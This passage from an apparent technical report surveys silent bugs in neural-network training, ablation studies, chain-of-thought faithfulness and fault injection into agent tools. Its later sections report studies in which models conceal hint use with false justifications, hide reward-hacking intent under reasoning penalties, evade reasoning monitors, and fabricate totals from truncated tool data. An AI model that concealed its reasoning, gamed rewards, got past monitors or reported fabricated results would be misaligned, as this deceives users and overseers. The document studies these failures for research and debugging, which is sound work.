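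TrainCheck's result of 18 out of 20 depends on having suitable examples to learn from. When it learned from five randomly chosen tutorial programs, it caught on average 76% of the errors it had caught before. One bug was in a feature that only 1 of the 15 available tutorials used. A person also has to review the violations TrainCheck reports. In one diagnosis, 48 of 100 were irrelevant. And because TrainCheck records a fingerprint of each set of weights instead of the values, its records can show that a step changed a bias but not whether the change was the right size. The shop model would satisfy a rule that every step must change the parameters.

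### Overfitting a single batch

The test that takes the least work is to train the model repeatedly on one small batch of examples and check that the loss drops. It needs neither a reference nor a healthy run. Almost any network can memorise a handful of examples, so if the model can't, there is usually a software defect, according to the textbook. But a model with a defect can still pass, as the shop model would, because its weights adapt and its loss falls almost to zero.

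*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) put 17 kinds of silent bug into healthy models to measure how many are missed by the test of overfitting one batch. The test caught 24% of the bugs in a first set of 103 models and 22% in a further 191. It caught 89% of the cases where the learning rate was zero, because the weights then never change, but none where the model mixed different examples in a batch together or processed padding it should have skipped, because the loss still falls. The torchtest2 tool, which caught 78% of the bugs in both sets, runs 18 checks on one batch. One check swaps one example for another and tests whether the outputs for the rest change. This check also found a real bug in GCViT, an image model in a popular library, whose predictions depended on which other images were in the batch.

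The injected bugs were an easy test, though, because all of them were in or close to the model. Gwardys also went through the 18 of TrainCheck's 20 errors that are publicly available, and judged that no test of the model alone could catch 15 of them. Those 15 were in places such as data transfers between GPUs, the compiler, the data loader and the training loop. Six of 9 silent bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow were also in such places. Testing only the model will miss most bugs of this sort, however good the tests are.

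Having a reference to compare with isn't always enough to find a bug. PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, has a compiler that rewrites a model's code to run faster, and testers can always compare the results with those of the original code. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, collected 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong results without an error. Five existing testing tools together caught 33.8% of the bugs in the team's benchmark. A comparison reveals a bug only if the test program triggers it, and many of these bugs need unusual code that the tools never generate. The team's own tool, which modifies existing tests to resemble past bugs, found 23 new ones.

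### Bugs that nobody noticed

All these catch rates come from bugs that somebody had already found or had introduced on purpose. Li and colleagues started from 2,542 reports that mentioned the compiler. Along the way they dropped 93 that the developers hadn't confirmed and 10 without a clear cause. The TrainCheck team likewise kept well-documented errors with known causes. These choices make sense for a study of causes, but they favour bugs that are easy to notice and explain.

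A study's criteria for including bug reports can distort its counts. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 bugs from three frameworks, counting only closed reports that were labelled "bug" and linked to an accepted fix. Nine came from Megatron-LM, fewer than the 14 silent bugs that TTrace detected in the same framework. The low count probably reflects how Megatron-LM's developers label their reports more than how many bugs it has.

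Zhang and colleagues found some of the bugs that the collections leave out. They took patterns from old bug reports, looked for similar mistakes in related PyTorch functions, and found 31 silent bugs that no one had reported. About three-quarters had been there for more than three years. A standard test, which compares results between two kinds of processor, would have missed 96% of them. So a tool that catches 90% of known silent bugs could be catching a much smaller, unknown share of all silent bugs.

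### When the wrong reward raises the score

A rising score can be as misleading as a falling loss. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If a bug made the program reward answers at random, one would expect the model to learn nothing.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this deliberately with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it with different rewards and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are the gains that Shao and colleagues report:

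| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A team with a broken checking program would have seen its model improve by 21 points and would have had little reason to look for a bug. The same rewards often did not improve models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

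Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards should push each habit up as often as down, but the training algorithm limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, typically to a change of 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by that much, because it would reach 108%, so the limit only blocks its falls, while a token at 2% can hit the limit in both directions. The pushes therefore don't cancel, and common habits become more common.

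Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and on AIME 2025, a newer competition, the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that bad rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data, but the objection is mainly about the test problems.

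Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement learning papers for this, including this one, because standard prompts alone gave the untrained models higher scores. The team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

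*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and limits. It also describes a third explanation, that the effect depends on how strong the model is. This is because the bias from the limit looks too small to explain the effect, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that other families improve. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with only an instruction to solve the maths problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Shao and colleagues had advised researchers to test their methods on several model families, which now looks like weaker protection than it did in 2025. A team that wants to know whether its reward works would also need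 to train the same model with a random reward.

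## Experiments that damage a network or its written reasoning

Training can adapt a network's weights to a bug, as it did in the shop model, but a finished network can also compensate for damage without further training. Researchers discovered this while studying what the parts of a language model do. They often use ablation, which means removing one part and measuring how much worse the model performs. Removing an important part often does surprisingly little harm, because later parts of the network make up for some of the loss.

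Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a researcher puts a mistake into that reasoning, the model may likewise still reach the right answer, sometimes without mentioning the mistake.

### What removing a part measures

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the result. Both add their output to a running total that passes up through the stack. At the top, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, with higher scores for more likely tokens.

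Since the total is a sum, a researcher can work out how much one part adds to the score of a particular token. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls this the part's direct effect. Its total effect is how much the score changes when a researcher removes the part and lets later parts respond. One would expect the total effect to be larger, because removing a part takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later parts that rely on it.

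Suppose a part has a direct effect of 2.0 on the score of the right token. If a researcher removes it and later parts make up 1.4 of the loss, the score falls by only 0.6. Judged by that drop, the part looks less important than one with a direct effect of 1.0 whose removal later parts don't compensate for.

McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed each layer's attention part and MLP in turn. To remove a part, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

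There were two reasons for the difference. One was that attention in a later layer contributed more than usual, as layer 20's did in one example when the team removed the attention part of layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The other was that some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, the same proportion as in the example above.

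An earlier study of a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, suggested that this ability to work around damage comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that tolerate breakage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect, which they call self-repair, in ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They removed single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention part. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied widely, even from token to token for the same head. Sometimes the later parts more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the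 head.

Part of the repair came from a step that researchers often ignore, in which the model rescales the running total to a standard size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. For example, suppose the right token has a score of 15, one head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head causes the rescaling to enlarge the remaining 14.5 by 2%. The score becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

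They also warn that ablation can put a network into internal states that no real input would produce. Some self-repair may therefore be a side effect of the experiment, so it is risky to assume that a network would compensate equally well for a real fault. A real fault may also affect many parts at once. The loading bug in gpt-oss-20b, for instance, damaged every expert, leaving none intact to compensate.

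### Backup or counterweight

A network can appear to repair itself without having a backup that is idle until something breaks. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a simple case in which a later part always cancels 70% of whatever an earlier part adds. If a researcher removes the earlier part, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the net loss is only 30% of what the earlier part added.

Both mechanisms fit the example of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.6. The table gives the combined contribution of the earlier and later parts to the correct token's score, assuming that the backup switches on only when the earlier part's signal is almost gone.

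| Later part | Nothing removed | Half the signal removed | All of it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Backup | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 |

Removing the whole signal lowers the score by 0.6 in both rows, so the result doesn't show whether the network has a counterweight or a backup. Removing half the signal distinguishes them, because the score falls by 0.3 with a counterweight and by 1.0 with a backup.

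The meaning of the 0.6 also differs between the two cases. With a backup, the earlier part supplies 2.0 in normal use, and ablation understates its contribution. With a counterweight, the pair together supplies only 0.6 in normal use, so ablation gives the correct net contribution and the direct effect of 2.0 overstates it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran the graded version of this experiment. They gave four open-weight models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, factual statements to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set those neurons to a series of values and measured how later units responded.

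They describe each setting as a dose:

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal value on the statement, m is the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner statement, and v is the value the researcher sets. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes any difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement.

Under this formula, the simplest kind of ablation, which sets a neuron to zero, can give opposite doses to the two statements in a pair. If a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2 for the true statement, well past a full reversal, and a dose of +2 for the false one, double the normal signal. A researcher who treated both as "removing the neuron" would be averaging the results of two opposite experiments.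 Replacing the neuron's output with its average value, or with its value on another prompt, also gives a dose that varies from pair to pair.

For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

"Own" is the unit's contribution when the dose is zero, and γ is the slope. A counterweight has a negative slope. The counterweight in the table has an "own" of 0 and a γ of −1.4, so it contributes −1.4 normally, −0.7 at half dose and nothing at dose zero. At a dose of −1 it would contribute +1.4, pushing towards the original verdict. A unit with a positive slope, which the team calls a relay, passes the signal on.

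Of 81 later units, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope that differed reliably from zero. The team fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the half doses. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, and explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In Gemma, one counterweight lowered the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 2.1 in normal use. As the team weakened and then reversed the signal, the counterweight's effect shrank to zero and then rose to +3.9.

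A backup that switched on at some threshold would have stayed flat and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent self-repair is mostly the loss of opposition that was already present. They found the same in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must identify which of two named people receives something. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights, although earlier work had described the behaviour as backup.

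This is good evidence for the true-or-false task, where the half doses could have contradicted the rule but didn't, and weaker evidence for a general account of self-repair. The team chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The test can't rule out a gentle curve, because the half doses lie between the fitted ones. The response also levels off beyond full reversal. The team didn't test the Chinchilla model, so layer 20 there may still act as a real backup.

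The weights provide some further support. The team measured how closely the output of the main neurons matched what each later unit reads, and this match predicted which units would respond most, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match predicted how much each unit mattered in the undamaged model about equally well. Because a unit's importance and the size of its response were closely related, it is hard to say which of them the match explains.

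The rescaling step accounted for at most 4.5% of the response the team checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because giving a neuron the opposite value might not shrink the running total the way removing a head does.

Someone debugging a network should damage a suspect part by several different amounts. If removing the part entirely has little effect, it may be idle, or a later part of the network may be cancelling or replacing its contribution.

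### Mistakes planted in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. If it is faithful, a fault in how the model reached its answer should be visible in the text. One way to test this is to change the text and see if the answer changes too.

This time, the agent in the March job has read both halves of the file, and its reasoning contains the line "51,000 + 33,000 = 84,000". A researcher changes the sum to 74,000 and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent answers $74,000, its answer depended on that line.

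The model might instead write that the sum should be 84,000 and answer $84,000. In an open correction like this, a reader can see both the error and the fix, and the text still accounts for the answer.

In a silent correction, the model answers $84,000 but leaves the wrong sum uncorrected in the text. The answer can't have come from that line, so the model must have reached it some other way, perhaps by adding the two subtotals again internally. Testers would call this strong coincidental correctness. The model may still have relied on the written subtotals, but a reader can no longer follow the written steps to the answer.

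Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced one step of a model's written reasoning with a wrong version, let the model write the rest, and compared the final answer with the original one. The answer changed often on some sets of questions and rarely on others. On most of the tasks, larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its written reasoning, because it could have corrected the mistake in the text it wrote afterward.

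In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee and colleagues (2024) put wrong numbers into the reasoning for mathematical word problems and checked whether the model acknowledged the error when it recovered. Overall, models recovered more often when the error was obvious or the context gave more evidence of the right value. But these conditions affected acknowledged and silent corrections differently, which suggests that the two come from different processes. If so, a count of all recoveries is a poor guide to how often a log will contain a visible correction.

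Planted mistakes may also be easier to correct than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them in steps the model had got right, so it is able to redo them. When a model makes its own mistake, it may have misread the question or lack the ability to do the step, and in either case redoing the step won't help. A planted mistake may also look out of place in the model's own writing. High recovery from planted mistakes therefore doesn't imply high recovery from natural ones.

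There is some evidence that models silently correct errors that no experimenter planted. In the first version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) report "restoration errors", in which a model makes a mistake in its reasoning and later continues as if it had written the correct value. The abstract of a later version drops these errors and concentrates on other kinds of unfaithful reasoning, such as arguing for "yes" both when asked if X is bigger than Y and when asked if Y is bigger than X. Researchers can't tell from a log what the model did instead of the written step, so they need an intervention to find out.

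### Hints that models don't mention

Another kind of experiment changes the question instead of the reasoning. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they assumed the hint was the cause and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report on this line of research.

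The researchers then trained models with rewards for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. According to Anthropic, the models learned to take the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer instead. Someone debugging such a model would find a plausible argument for the answer in the log but no mention of the hint that led to it.

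Both models date from early 2025, and there is newer evidence that a missing mention may prove less than it seems to. According to Exame, a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava shows that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint towards option C might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument might then actually produce the answer. The text leaves out the hint but accurately describes the steps that followed. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness.

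The 25% and 39% figures are therefore poor estimates of how much of the reasoning is faithful, but they are still useful for debugging, where the aim is to find the original cause. If a bad hint gave the model its answer, an accurate account of the later steps won't lead an engineer back to the hint.

Written reasoning can also mislead a reader who knows exactly what to look for. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked logs of the older GPT-6 Astra for rule violations. It missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it was given only the agent's actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't give the number of logs or explain the change, and the institute points out that related models may share blind spots. In other experiments, written reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions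 alone didn't reveal. Adding the reasoning to a log therefore may not make faults easier to find.

### A penalty applied to the reasoning

If a model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut (a way to score well without doing the task as intended), developers may want to train that out. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised such "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

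Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't measure Gemini 4 Argon itself.

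During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start. It would have mentioned about 89 and taken 11 silently. If the 26% rise in those features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the model later took 126 on the same number of tasks, mentioning about 80 and taking 46 silently. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The count of words fell much further, perhaps because the model wrote less about each shortcut, or less about ones it considered and didn't take. Either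 way, the count was a bad measure of what the model was doing.

To check whether the penalty caused the change, Google looked at a comparable run without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the fall, though with only two runs, some of the difference could be chance. The fault is valuable evidence because it was accidental and led to the same kind of concealment as OpenAI's deliberate penalties.

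Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. This should help keep the reasoning informative, but models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody knew when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

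## Experiments that break an agent's tools

Researchers can plant a mistake in a model's reasoning to test whether the model catches errors in its own text. They can also plant faults in the results that an agent's tools return. Because they choose the fault, they know exactly what went wrong and at which step, which an engineer looking at a failed run usually doesn't know.

### How the experiment works

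Suppose a researcher wants to test how the March agent handles a faulty file reader. The researcher starts with a working file reader and puts a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes every call through unchanged until the agent first opens the sales file, then returns only 1,000 of the 2,000 rows. The researcher also chooses whether the fault is persistent, so that every retry returns the same 1,000 rows, or transient, so that a retry may return all 2,000.

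The agent also does the same job with no fault in its tools. Without this run, the researcher might blame the fault for a mistake the agent would have made anyway.

The researcher then scores separately whether the agent treated the result as a problem, whether it changed its plan, and whether it reached the goal. An agent that never notices the missing rows needs a different fix from one that notices but can't find another way to read them.

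*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) kept the three scores separate. Most of the earlier studies it reviews measured the end result. ReliabilityBench injects faults such as timeouts and partial responses, then checks the state the agent leaves its environment in. ToolMaze uses tasks that an agent can complete with more than one set of tools, and recovery fell most when the fault gave no error. PALADIN trained agents on examples of tool errors and raised their recovery rate from about 24% to 90%, but these were execution errors, which usually come with a message.

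A planted fault may never take effect. Two of Kraishan's four faults took effect only if the agent called a particular tool, and in more than a quarter of the trials of those two faults, it never did. Kraishan left these trials out, so the results for both faults cover only the runs in which the agent chose the affected tool.

Whether an agent noticed a fault is also harder to score than the final result. Kraishan had an LLM judge read what the agent wrote after the fault and decide, yes or no, whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The judge agreed with a human in 86% of 92 trials. Agreement on a finer, three-category scale was so poor that Kraishan dropped that scale.

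### Truncated data and locked files

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had a second route to the answer. The experiment included nine types of fault and 2,100 faulted runs. An LLM judge compared each final answer with the known correct answer and marked it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

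They use "fabricated" for any wrong or unsupported result that the agent states as fact, not only for made-up figures. In their example, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported a total of 32,000 "across all rows" when the right answer was 48,750. The agent had correctly added the rows it received, so this is the same false success as the $51,000 in the March job. Their "honest failure" is also broad, since it includes runs that ended without any answer.

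The share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Fabrication rates ranged from 6% to 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 63% of runs, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated in 19% of runs, compared with under 6% for DeepSeek-V4. Comparing the two models by success rate alone would miss this larger difference.

The type of fault also affected how runs ended. Agents fabricated results in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned truncated data, but in only 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. Of the runs where access was denied, 78.1% ended in honest failure. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does. Their measure supports this, but the fault type explains only about 6% of the variance in fabrication, and the model about 4%.

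The figure for truncated data is probably too low. The team assigned this fault to 324 runs, but it had no effect in about 100 of them, for instance because the call returned only one row. If none of those runs ended in fabrication, the fabrication rate among runs with degraded data was about 56%.

Comparing truncated data with a locked file also mixes two differences, because a locked file is hard to get around as well as easy to notice. The team therefore ran a cleaner test, in which the same call failed just as persistently and only the content it returned changed:

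| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents that saw a denial fabricated less than half as often. The share of honest failures hardly changed, and correct answers rose by nearly as much as fabrication fell. This suggests that agents mostly respond to a denial by looking for the data elsewhere, and that locked files led to so many honest failures because the agents had few ways around the lock.

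Another test supports this. The team had blocked agents from changing file permissions. When it lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success on locked files rose from 10% to 82%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4%. Changing a file's permissions may not be a good recovery, though, since in an office somebody may have locked the file for a reason.

### Silent ingestion

According to Kaynar and colleagues, the main cause of fabrication is "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, doesn't retry or flag a problem, and builds its answer on that data. They contrast this with a more obvious explanation, that an agent retries a broken tool until it is running out of steps and then makes something up.

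Their best evidence comes from the faults that returned truncated or garbled data. In 91% of the runs where such a fault fired, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 28% of those runs ended in fabrication. These faults were persistent, so repeating the call would have returned the same bad data. The agent needed to compare the data with something else, such as a row count.

They also report that agents fabricated in 21% of runs with at most one retry and 7% of runs with three or more. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the count includes only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a truncated result doesn't visibly fail. Runs with truncated data therefore tend to fall in the low-retry group whatever the agent did, and their high fabrication rate raises the rate for that group.

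To reduce fabrication, the team added a monitor. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched each run and advised the agent once an error appeared. Before the system accepted a final answer, code checked whether the figures in it appeared in any tool result, and recomputed sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. The second model also checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

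With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain may come from the monitor's advice, because the monitoring model was stronger than any of the agents. An earlier version of the monitor, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The monitor helped much less with truncated data. Fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, and when the final check used only code, fabrication didn't fall at all. In the March job, such a check would fail because the code would add up the same 1,000 rows, get $51,000 and approve the answer. In 224 of the 324 runs assigned this fault, the monitor never acted, because no error triggered it.

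*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a similar limit, using faults copied from real production incidents. Its detector caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text. About two thirds of the faulted runs completed their task. Where the bad value could be tracked, it spread to later steps in about a fifth of runs, and about two thirds of those still passed.

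Silent failures also occur when no one has deliberately broken a tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, argues that they are failures of the whole chain, from the agent through the connecting code to the tool. For example, a file reader might correctly mark its result as incomplete, but the code that passes the result to the agent might drop the mark. Testing the file reader alone would not reveal the problem.

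### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Kraishan's experiment tested six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated environments such as a file system and a travel booking service. The three "loud" faults, which showed the agent an error message, were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The "quiet" fault returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing.

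| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% with a quiet one. The three loud faults require quite different next steps from the agent, but their rates are within one percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of a result. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to catch a wrong value it has to compare the value with something, such as noticing that a car's fuel level is higher than its tank's capacity.

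The 58.8% also overstates how often agents caught the wrong value, because they reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials, where the call had succeeded. If false alarms were equally common in the faulted trials and unrelated to the fault, agents caught the wrong value in about 44% of those trials ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)).

Kraishan counts a trial as a recovery if the environment ends in the same state as in a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a mismatch after a fault doesn't by itself show that the fault caused it. After a timeout, 40% of trials didn't match, which is less than four points worse than the clean runs and could be chance. Only the missing tool clearly made recovery less likely.

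This variation can also make a real effect look smaller. Suppose each clean run reaches its usual end state 80% of the time and otherwise ends somewhere different each time. Two clean runs then match 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), close to Kraishan's figure. If a fault lowers the chance of reaching the usual state from 80% to 50%, a faulted run matches a clean one 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), about the same as with the missing tool. The match rate therefore falls by only 24 points, although the chance of reaching the usual state fell by 30.

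So a recovery rate means little without the matching rate for clean runs. Even with both rates, some recoveries may be failures, because a faulted run counts as a recovery if it makes the same mistake as the clean run. The clean rate was also uncertain (95% confidence interval 53% to 73%), so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A wrong value looks almost harmless by this measure, which covers what the agent did to its environment but not what it told the user. An agent that adds up only half the March file doesn't change the file, so it would count as having recovered even though it reported a wrong total of $51,000. Kaynar and colleagues graded the answer itself, which is probably one reason faulty data did so much more harm in their study.

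Agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed a problem (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%). But a missing tool is easy to notice and hard to get around, while a wrong value is easy to miss and rarely changes the end state, so pooling the faults hides any benefit of noticing. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio was 1.3, which could be chance.

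### Stronger models and the same wrong value

The agents in both studies are much less capable than the best agents of late 2026. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on tasks from online shopping platforms. In one example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain "fan tokens". A tool that should list the user's interest as local sports returns "blockchain" instead.

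This experiment gave every model the same recorded history up to one tool result, whereas each agent in the experiments above reached the fault by its own route. The tool result was correct, plausibly wrong or an explicit failure, and the model then continued freely. The set has 167 such points, each in all three versions. Repeating the same tool call returned the right value, so a model could always recover.

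The models completed 72 to 83% of the tasks when their tools returned correct values, 51 to 56% when the tools failed explicitly, and 28 to 40% when the tools returned wrong values. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with wrong values, but even its success rate fell from 77% to 40%. The models noticed the wrong value in 21 to 34% of cases.

That is lower than Kraishan's 58.8%, but it doesn't show that stronger models notice less, because Zhang and colleagues counted a model as noticing only if it identified the problem and acted on it. They had also picked plausible values. Models were worst at noticing a category that was too broad or too narrow (10%) and best at noticing a number in the wrong range (34%). A model may be able to spot a wrong category only by checking it against other information it has about the user.

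When a model noticed the problem and called the source tool again, it completed the task 66% of the time, compared with 39% when it noticed but didn't call the tool again. Some models got usable data from the second call and still failed. One recovered the right timestamps, then changed its definition of the period it was supposed to examine and chose the wrong comment. A tool that is really broken might well return the same wrong value on a second call, so recovery would be harder than in this test.

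### Whether reasoning helps

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. It rose for every model and every type of fault, and with truncated data it rose from 38% to 52%. Reasoning therefore seems to protect against silent ingestion.

Kraishan's results seem to contradict this. Kraishan compared three "reasoning" models, which have a separate thinking phase before they respond, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

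The two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from an agent and changed nothing else. Kraishan compared models that have an extra thinking phase with models that don't. The models without one could still reason and were prompted to work step by step. In some pairs, the two models may also differ in their training.

The studies also measured different things. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote after the tool result, so an agent that noticed a problem and worked around it without mentioning it would count as not noticing. If reasoning models do this more often, they would appear to notice less while changing their actions more, which is what Kraishan found. Kraishan suggests instead that the thinking phase helps a model come up with a different action more than it helps it check a value. These data aren't enough to tell which explanation is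 right.

Most of Kraishan's faulted trials also involved loud faults, so the 9.3-point difference doesn't show that reasoning models are worse at catching wrong values in particular. It was clear only in the Qwen family. The difference was less robust for Claude and could be due to chance for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

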